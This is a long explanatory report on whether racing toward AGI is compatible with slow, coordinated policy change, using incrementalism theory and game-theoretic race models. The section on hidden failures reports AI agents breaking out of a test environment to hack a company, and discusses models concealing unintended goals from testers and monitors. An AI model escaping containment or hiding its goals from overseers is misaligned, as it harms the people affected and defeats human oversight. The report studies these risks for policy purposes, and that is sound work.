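# Can a race to build artificial general intelligence be combined with slow, coordinated, step-by-step change?

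## The question and the background it needs

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), each published an essay calling for limits on its progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would include speed limits, and announced that his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI systems may become. Neither company offered to leave the competition. OpenAI wrote that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they work out common standards. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record according to KTVU's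 *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and its investors presumably want it to keep up with its competitors.

This report asks whether a company or a country can race to build artificial general intelligence while also following an incremental strategy. Racing means developing AI at a pace set by the wish to stay ahead of rivals, with less caution than the developer would otherwise choose. The incremental strategy is to change a few rules or limits at a time, by small amounts and in coordination with others, and to observe the effects before the next change. Some people want to race because they want the benefits of very capable AI soon, or fear that someone worse will build it first. Others want incremental change over a decade or more. Both November essays assume that some combination is possible, although a developer in a hurry seems to have no time to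 observe the effects of each change.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. An example would be a single system that could prepare a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and repair its software, each to the standard of a competent professional. Definitions vary, which matters when someone forecasts a date for AGI or proposes a rule that depends on it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for instance, uses a more demanding definition, a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks.

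Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, has designed quantum circuits that in some cases improved on published ones by a factor of ten or more. That is a superhuman result in one narrow field. A superintelligence, which nobody has built, would have the same kind of advantage in chemistry, law, military planning and persuasion at once.

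A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status without changing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with a score of 65. Both were frontier models that month, but at recent rates of progress, probably neither will be in two years.

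Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running AI. People measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or, more crudely, in chips. A government could cap it by setting a maximum number of operations for any single model. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on enormous amounts of data, and the first and broadest stage of training is called pretraining. Running a finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot a question, is called inference.

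Companies can use inference compute for research as well as for serving customers. For example, an AI agent that writes code for the next model runs on inference compute. Some proposals therefore divide compute by purpose rather than into training and inference. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, discussed one such proposal in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. The proposed law would require companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and leave 20% for research and development.

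That coding agent is also an example of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. When each improved system helps produce a further improvement, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which each version of Claude builds the next one without human involvement. Writers disagree about how much of the process must be automated before the term applies. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, which nobody has yet demonstrated. Business Standard uses it for AI that helps build more capable successors, potentially with less human involvement, and in that looser sense it has already begun.

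### How fast the frontier is moving

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is the length of task it can complete. Researchers take a set of tasks, mostly in software, record how long each takes a skilled person, and find the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of twelve hours a year after that. The last increase is eightfold in a year, or a doubling every four months. The earlier trend was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold in a year.

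METR, the Californian nonprofit that maintains this measure, said in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had already reached that level. Kokotajlo thinks the trend has become faster than exponential, but 80,000 Hours adds that this is hard to tell because the benchmark is saturated. So the four-month doubling describes progress up to about the spring of 2026, and the test can't show whether that pace has since continued, sped up or slowed.

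The best evidence for the second half of the year comes from inside one company. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. METR takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

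The evidence that AI is speeding up progress seems stronger than the evidence for how much. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Most of the tasks also had clear right answers, unlike much real research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full. Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress unless the ratings are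 inflated or most of the gain is lost between one person's work and a better model.

Anthropic also publishes an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that the share was 26% in August 2026. Anthropic's figure for February was under 1%. Claude still leads this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the 26% figure may be unreliable. The rise over six months is more reliable if the company rated both months in the same way.

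### Research, training, release and adoption

A call to "slow down AI" can refer to at least four activities. Companies research how to build better models, train a model, and release it to everyone or to selected customers. Then other people adopt it, and hospitals, banks and armies change how they work. Any one of these activities can slow down while the others continue at full speed.

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to training. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it does not affect the models customers already use. A separate measure announced the same day, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, slows research. In September 2026, OpenAI held back the release of a model that already existed when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI has also slowed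 release for most people by limiting GPT-6 Cyber, a computer security model, to customers it has approved.

Slower release may do little to slow research. The acceleration that METR described came from unreleased internal models at Anthropic, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. A rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them. Such a rule could even widen the gap between what a company can do and what the public knows it can do.

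The adoption of AI can move at a different pace from its capabilities. 80,000 Hours summarises Kokotajlo's view that even if capabilities were frozen at today's level, AI would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over the next twenty years, because people have so far put existing models to only a fraction of their possible uses. Capabilities could also advance without wider adoption, as when a country bans AI from its courts and schools while its companies keep training stronger models. Kokotajlo would like companies to automate miscellaneous other jobs first and AI research last, and complains that they have started with AI research.

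This ambiguity causes some of the disagreement about whether speed and caution are compatible. Someone who wants hospitals to have better diagnostic tools next year and someone who wants a ten-year limit on automated AI research may disagree less than they think.

### Pauses, delays and slowdowns

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which frontier capabilities advance. A pause is a slowdown that reduces the rate to zero. Amodei (2026) relies on this difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and then argues for slowing down.

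People also use "pause" when only one company stops, which causes confusion. When OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, development continued elsewhere, and Anthropic completed a training run at around the same time. One company's pause can at most slow the frontier, and it may not do even that if a rival was already ahead.

How long a slowdown lasts matters as much as how deep it is. If the length of task that AI can complete is still doubling every four months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks and eightfold in a year. A one-year delay would have some uses, such as giving a company time to repair its security, but afterwards each doubling would still take four months. If three doublings were instead spread over ten years, each would take forty months, and a government might see what one had done before the next arrived.

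*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's team published in 2026, shows what a slowdown on the longer scale might look like. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent this, progress continues at closer to its historical pace, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The plan also includes a pause in the mid-2030s, when the parties stop at AI that outperforms top human experts. They can stay there indefinitely if they have not solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. The slowdown applies only to frontier AI development. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work.

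Kokotajlo is not sure that even a decade would be enough. A slowdown of several decades would give more time for alignment research, but it would have to last through many changes of government in every participating country and the retirement of nearly everyone who negotiated it. Two chief executives can agree by telephone to a delay of some months, at least if competition law allows it. Such an informal agreement would not hold for thirty years, so similar proposals can need quite different institutions depending on how long they are meant to last.

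### What has to be settled

Whether a race to AGI can be combined with slow, coordinated, step-by-step change depends on three questions. The first is whether the two strategies conflict in principle or only in their usual forms. A developer might be able to hurry in some activities and hold back in others, or hurry now to be careful later.

The speed of institutions also matters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics in the age of AI to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. We can measure this slowness by the response lag, the time between a problem appearing and a corrective change taking effect. If a law takes two years and the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, that length will have grown 64-fold before the law applies. Could any institution react within months, and would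 anyone trust it with the power to do so?

The last question is whether rivals would comply. A shared pace holds only if companies and countries keep to it even when they could gain by going a little faster, and when they cannot easily see what the others are doing. OpenAI complained in November that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies hold themselves to comparable standards.

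## Changing a few things at a time: what the strategy requires

Suppose several governments cap the compute that a company may use to train a single model, and now want to raise the cap. The cap is a policy variable, meaning something that an authority or a group of companies can set and later change. Under the incremental strategy, the governments would all raise it a little at the same time and leave most other rules alone. They would write down beforehand what they expected to happen, wait long enough to find out whether it did, and then raise the cap again, keep it or put it back. The waiting is essential, because a government that made small changes every week without looking at the results wouldn't learn from them.

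This definition does not specify how fast AI should advance. Small steps could follow each other quickly if the effects of each showed within days. So the strategy is compatible with a race only if people can learn from each step before the next one begins. Most of the thinking on when such learning works is older than modern AI and comes from philosophy, political science, technology policy and economics.

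### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher of science Karl Popper defended what he called piecemeal social engineering in a 1940 lecture, reprinted in full in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022). He opposed the Utopian politician, who first draws up a blueprint of the ideal state and then rebuilds society to match. Popper preferred to look for the worst existing evils and change one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the arbitration courts. If a reform of that size goes wrong, the damage is modest and readjustment is fairly easy. People can also agree more readily that something causes suffering than on what an ideal society would look like.

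Popper's main reason was that nobody has enough experience of rebuilding whole societies to predict the results. A sweeping reform doesn't supply that experience because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, changing many institutions together makes it too difficult to untangle causes and effects. Popper expected the objection that engineers design entire factories from blueprints, and he replied that they can do so because they have already made their mistakes on earlier machines. He also thought that a ruler with a grand plan has to ignore many complaints, and so loses the information he needs to tell whether the plan is working.

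The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that exhaustive analysis works only for very simple problems, so most officials make do with a series of limited comparisons. He imagined an official responsible for inflation. The official could list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, work out how much of one is worth giving up for another, and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all markets. Or the official could aim to keep prices level, allow for a few other goals and disregard the rest.

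Lindblom's incrementalism also had a political side. Genus and Stirling (2018) describe it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* as a process in which policy moves from the status quo by relatively small changes, while the people affected continually adjust to one another and so prevent the worst mistakes of central planning. The small changes can add up to a large one. Bendor (2015) judges in *Incrementalism* that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well.

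David Collingridge applied similar ideas to technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He is best known for the dilemma that people can easily change a technology early in its life, when they don't know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. Anyone could have altered its design in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the problems of air pollution and leaded petrol.

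Collingridge advised dealing with this problem by making decisions that are easy to correct, and did not think better forecasting would solve it. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and it should do little damage, which they can soon repair. According to Genus and Stirling, he found the opposite qualities in nuclear power and the American space shuttle. Both had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. A data centre for training frontier models arguably has all of these. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later study of how the dilemma works out in practice, found that "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" were among the issues that were harder to manage. That phrase is a fair description of AI.

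Correctability takes money and time, as Collingridge accepted. Croy objects that if nobody can predict a new technology's effects, nobody can say how much correctability is worth either. The mistakes might turn out to be rare or trivial, and it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility when a problem is urgent. But Croy also thinks that with most technologies, people are somewhere between knowing nothing about the effects and learning about them too late, and that slow development is justified where experience already points to serious dangers. On this view, how much to slow AI development depends on how likely and how severe its failures are.

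### How large a step to take

William Brainard, an American economist, gave a mathematical argument for smaller moves under uncertainty. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered policymakers who do not know exactly how strongly their own actions will affect the economy. In the simplest case, a central bank wants to close a gap of size g, and moving its interest rate by x closes ax of it. The bank doesn't know a. It knows only that a has an average value of m and a standard deviation of s. If the bank wants the smallest expected squared miss, it has to minimise

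(g − mx)² + s²x².

The second term grows with the size of the move, because a bigger move multiplies the bank's uncertainty about its own effect. The best choice is

x = (g/m) × 1/(1 + s²/m²).

A bank that was sure of the effect would move by g/m. If the standard deviation of the effect is half its average, the bank should move by 80% of that amount, and if the two are equal, by half. In the standard models that *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) describes, uncertainty about outside shocks gives the bank no reason to move less, because those shocks add to the outcome whatever the bank does.

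The economist Alan Blinder, commenting as a central banker, said that policymakers should work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that he thought this advice extremely wise but admitted that the result is not robust. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, likewise notes that a substantial body of work since 1967 has shown that the advice does not apply in every case. Doing less in total is also different from doing the same amount more gradually. Brainard's original result supports doing less. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends that result to many periods and finds that gradual adjustment is generally best there.

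Brainard's result gives advocates of an AI slowdown less support than it might seem to. If regulators don't know how strongly a cap on compute will affect progress, the formula implies they should tighten the cap by less than they otherwise would. It supports small steps in capability only for someone who controls capability, and in a race nobody does. In Brainard's simple problem, the gap also stays the same size while the bank decides what to do. As chair of the US Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell compared the principle to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown potency, in a remark quoted by the Banque de France. Small doses are sensible when the patient is stable, but they may never catch up with an illness that doubles every four months.

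### Four conditions

These arguments suggest that changing a few things at a time works when four conditions hold:

- The effects of each step become visible soon, before anyone has to decide on the next.
- Few things change at once, so that people can tell which change caused which effect.
- People can reverse a mistake at a cost they are willing to pay.
- No single step is catastrophic, since nobody can learn from a mistake that they do not survive.

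Popper relied on people being able to tell causes apart and on mistakes doing only modest damage, and Collingridge relied on people finding mistakes quickly and correcting them easily. Lindblom's mutual adjustment also needs visible effects, because people can't object to a policy whose results they can't see. These conditions depend on one another. For example, an authority's power to withdraw a model within an hour does little good if the fault takes two years to show.

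### How far capability moves before a correction

A simple calculation gives an idea of how soon a correction must arrive. If capability doubles every D months and the response lag is L months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the correction arrives. The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast.

| Response lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 40 months |
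|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 64 times | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 1.04 times |

The top left figure comes from the earlier example of a law that takes two years to pass. If progress slows to one doubling a year, capability grows fourfold before the law passes. If progress doesn't slow but some faster body can act within two months, capability grows by a factor of only about 1.4 before that body acts.

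Only the ratio of the response lag L to the doubling time D matters, so halving the lag helps as much as halving the rate of progress. A legislature that takes two years to respond when capability doubles every forty months is in about the same position as a regulator that takes two months when capability doubles every four. This is the main reason to think that a fast race and small steps might be compatible in principle. To keep capability from more than doubling between a problem and its correction, the lag must be no longer than the doubling time, which can be achieved by responding faster or by slowing progress.

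Shortening the lag may be hard, because some delays have little to do with how urgent people think a problem is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mentions the US approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency authorisation almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. This delay occurred in a rich country, during a pandemic, when the evidence was already available. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by 19% in one month.

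The formula leaves out a good deal. Danger may not rise in proportion to capability. A model that can complete tasks 64 times as long might mostly write longer software, while a much smaller improvement might let a model escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Capability can also reach the public in jumps. If a company releases one model a year while capability doubles every four months, the public gets an eightfold jump on release day, however fast the regulator is. L may also change as AI spreads, since officials could use AI to work faster or could face ten urgent problems instead of one.

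### Can people learn as fast as AI changes?

In a paper for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they think the response lag will be far too long. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the number of AI systems of a given ability that available chips can run grows about 25-fold a year, because inference becomes about ten times more efficient and the hardware for it increases about two and a half times. If that growth continues once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow much faster.

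To show what such rapid change would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not think or negotiate ten times as fast, so a closer comparison is an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that by default there would be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

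Their forecast depends on current trends continuing at least until AI research effort matches human effort, which may not happen. They also expect research to speed up greatly in mathematics and computer science, but less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. A medicines regulator might therefore keep up while an AI regulator fell far behind. They think AI advisers could also help officials a lot, although the speed of human thought and institutional timetables would still limit how quickly decisions are made.

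But the words "by default" matter most. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly recommend preparing for fast progress, for instance by designing institutions before anyone needs them, and they do not claim that it is worse overall. In their argument, D is very small and L is almost unchanged. If a slowdown raised D again, there would be time for trial and error. Their argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that anyone can race and learn step by step at the same time, but people who are willing to go slower have hardly any reason to doubt the incremental strategy because of it.

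### Failures that stay hidden

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an interview later that month, the 80,000 Hours host asked Daniel Kokotajlo why companies can't simply learn from such incidents and fix the problems as they go. Kokotajlo replied that some failures become apparent only after it is too late. If a very capable AI agent has unintended goals and understands its own situation, it might conceal those goals until it no longer needs to. Testing may therefore miss a whole category of potentially catastrophic faults, and slower progress does not by itself solve that problem.

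This objection is worse for the incremental strategy than a long response lag would be. An institution that can act within a day gains nothing from its speed if it notices the problem too late to correct it. Taking smaller steps wouldn't necessarily help either. A hundred steps without an incident could mean that the AI is safe, or only that it behaves well while people are watching, and the record would look the same in both cases.

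A good reply is that many failures are visible and people can still learn from small ones. The Hugging Face hack was visible, and 80,000 Hours describes it as a combination of building blocks that people had already seen separately, which suggests that the earlier, smaller incidents were a warning. Less capable models are presumably also worse at hiding things, so there may be a period in which attempts at deception are clumsy enough to catch. Researchers can use that period to study deception and build better instruments. The plan that Kokotajlo's team published includes separately trained AI systems that monitor one another, teams that try to defeat those defences, and interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model.

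But the warnings did not prevent the hack, so a visible failure helps only if someone acts on it. People may also learn the wrong lesson from it. When developers train a model until it stops failing their tests, they may have removed the fault or trained the model to hide it better. A long run of harmless incidents could also persuade the public that the warnings were alarmist, just as the stakes were rising.

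Trial and error therefore seems well suited to crude misbehaviour, unreliable products and many kinds of misuse, where someone notices the harm, but it is poorly suited to concealed misalignment. To guard against it, a sensible authority would want positive evidence that a model is safe, not just an absence of trouble, before allowing the next step. Gathering that evidence takes time, and nobody knows how much.

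### Separate causes, reversible steps and survivable mistakes

Telling causes apart is difficult when companies are in a hurry. Kokotajlo expects there might be several paradigm shifts before superintelligence, each with multiple training runs and many training adjustments. Meanwhile, rivals release their own models, and customers find new uses for all of them. Even METR, with access to the company's internal data, could only tentatively say how much of the acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI. Outsiders trying to trace a rise in fraud or unemployment to a particular model would have much less data.

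Developers can make the effects of a change easier to identify by training two models that differ in a single respect, or by releasing a model to a few users first, as OpenAI aims to do under its policy of gradual release. Governments face a trade-off, because coordination removes the comparison group. If every country raises its cap on the same day, no country keeps the old cap for comparison. By contrast, Popper's everyday experiments, such as a new tax or a new kind of life insurance, left most of the world unchanged. Countries could partly remedy this by sharing a limit on the pace of frontier development and varying their other rules, such as those on AI in schools or on who pays for the damage AI does.

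Some steps are much easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, but it can't recall a model whose internal numbers it has published for anyone to download, and researchers can't forget a training method once they know it works. Adoption also makes a step harder to reverse. Collingridge called a technology entrenched when changing it would mean changing many others that depend on it, and a hospital that has reorganised its staff and records around an AI system faces this problem. He also saw competition as an obstacle to correction because, as Genus and Stirling explain, competitors can become so absorbed in improving the same technology that they stop exploring alternatives.

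Even a slowdown may be hard to undo. If countries hold AI research back for years while chips accumulate, they create an overhang of unused potential that allows a sudden jump when the restraint ends. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that rivals whose agreement collapsed might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Reversing the rule would not restore the old situation, so his plan would also have the parties destroy the data centres built since the deal.

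Smaller steps seem less likely to cause a sudden catastrophe, since engineers can reason more easily about a model that resembles the last one. But almost all the benefit comes from noticing a problem after the first few steps and stopping. Suppose a large step has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and developers replace it with ten small steps that each have a 1% chance. If they learn nothing along the way and the risks are independent, the total risk is still 9.6%.

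Collingridge advised avoiding decisions that can't be taken incrementally. For AI, this would rule out any step after which people could no longer switch the systems off or overrule them, because nobody could try such a step for six months and then reverse it. Developers could still hand research over to AI gradually, provided they could tell how close they were to losing that control.

Following the advice might require the kind of decision that Collingridge and Popper distrusted. An agreement between the United States and China to stop runaway automated AI research would change many things at once, and nobody has experience of enforcing one. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that urgent, large-scale problems raise serious questions for incrementalism, and answer in part that small changes can add up to radical ones. That takes time, and at the recent pace of AI there may not be enough. If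 so, governments would have to take one large step, with little idea of its effects, before they could proceed by small ones.

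## What makes AI development a race, and why racing undermines gradual change

An agreement to stop runaway AI research would require every developer to slow down even though its rivals might not. Whether a developer would accept depends on how much it expects to lose by finishing second and how much harm it expects if anyone hurries. Researchers have studied such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models are crude, but they help show where people who favour racing and people who favour restraint disagree.

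### When competition becomes a race

Competition becomes a race only if the prize depends on being first and caution slows competitors down. Two bakeries on the same street compete without racing because the one that opens second can still earn a good living, so its owner has little reason to skip a fire inspection to open a week earlier. *AI race*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes much the same conditions, in which the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and each team can speed up by relaxing its safety precautions.

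If either condition is missing, the pressure to be careless mostly disappears. Drug companies gain a great deal by patenting a medicine first, but regulators make all of them complete clinical trials, so no company can get ahead by skipping the trials. Crash tests may delay a car maker by months, but it can still sell plenty of cars because buyers don't much care which model came out first. So AI developers could stop racing and still compete if they lost less by coming second, or if all of them had to spend the same time on safety.

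### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so taking precautions slows a team down.

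The winner's safety level, s, then determines the outcome for everyone. With probability s the AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

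The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose that n teams compete and nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. That costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

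s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, but teams in a five-team race choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Each of the five is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, but a small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount. Reducing hostility (e) to 0.5 lowers the risk with five teams from 60% to 20%.

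Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones compensate by taking more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on how close the runner-up is. At e = 1, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. The formulas give these overall risks for µ = 2 and e = 1:

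| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The paper shows that more teams and more information usually make a race more dangerous, but there are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to skimp on safety. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. When skill matters little and hostility is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

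The result about information complicates the incremental strategy, which depends on people observing the effects of each step. Public capability scores help a government see how fast AI is changing, but they also let the leading company see how small its lead is. However, the model doesn't include agreements between rivals. Rivals who have promised to hold back need some information about each other, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

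The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real companies, and real developers can change their precautions as they go. The model also assumes that the worst possible defeat is exactly as bad as a disaster, because e never exceeds 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A government might well think that human extinction is much worse than coming second to a foreign rival, and allowing for this can change what kind of game the race is.

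### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In the model, two countries each choose between steady development and a faster approach with less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B from using the technology later. If either country races, both suffer a harm c, such as loss of control or new weapons of mass destruction.

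Suppose A is 10 and B is 2. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first, but a country that races against a restrained rival has an 80% chance. If the harm is 1, that country's payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 7.4. The table shows one country's payoff in each case, first with a harm of 1 and then with a harm of 4, with everything else unchanged.

| What the countries do | Its payoff if the harm is 1 | Its payoff if the harm is 4 |
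|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Both race | 5 | 2 |

When the harm is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives 7.4 instead of 6, and if the rival races, racing gives 5 instead of 2.6. So both countries race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

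When the harm is 4, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (a payoff of 6 rather than 4.4), but it still does better to race if its rival races (2 rather than −0.4). This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each country prefers to hold back if it can be confident that the other will too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the same structure a trust dilemma.

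The switch from racing to restraint happens when the harm reaches 2.4. Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, and being first is worth 8 more than being second, so racing is worth an extra 2.4 before subtracting the harm. If second place were worth 8 instead of 2, the switch would happen at 0.6. Anything that raises the value of second place, such as a promise to share the benefits, therefore makes restraint easier to sustain.

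But a stag hunt does not guarantee restraint, because both countries racing is also an equilibrium. With these numbers, holding back is the better bet if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than 2.4/c. A country must be more than 60% sure that its rival will hold back if the harm is 4, but only more than 24% sure if the harm is 10. Greater harm therefore reduces the assurance a country needs, but it always needs some.

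Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Restraint can then last even when the harm is only 1, provided that steady development has a higher payoff than racing in each round before AGI arrives. The payoff must be about 0.16 higher per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1.4 higher if the chance is 50%. Rivals would therefore probably find it easier to agree while AGI still seemed some way off. But companies probably wouldn't earn more by holding back, since launching a better product sooner usually brings in more customers.

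### Is racing rational or self-defeating?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be unstable. Any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could put it behind permanently, and would be tempted to break the agreement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay that disagrees with him, also quotes a newer argument by Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates. Ash says that countries can deter each other with nuclear weapons because they can build them without using them, but that building AGI is the same act as using it. A country that held back while its rival secretly succeeded would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

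The essay replies that a country may have reason to hold back even without a threat of retaliation, because its own AI might destroy it. If the rival holds back, racing brings a win with probability 1 − q and doom with probability q, while holding back changes nothing. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, racing is worse than holding back when q exceeds 1/(1 + k). Ash's threshold of 50% is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

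This seems to me[ant] to settle less than the essay's title suggests.

The worse a possible defeat would be, the more assurance a country needs before it holds back, although the threshold does not change. A country that expects losing the race to mean permanent foreign rule will want to be very sure that its rival will hold back too. Aschenbrenner's point about how easily a government could break out of a deal therefore remains serious, even if the game is a stag hunt.

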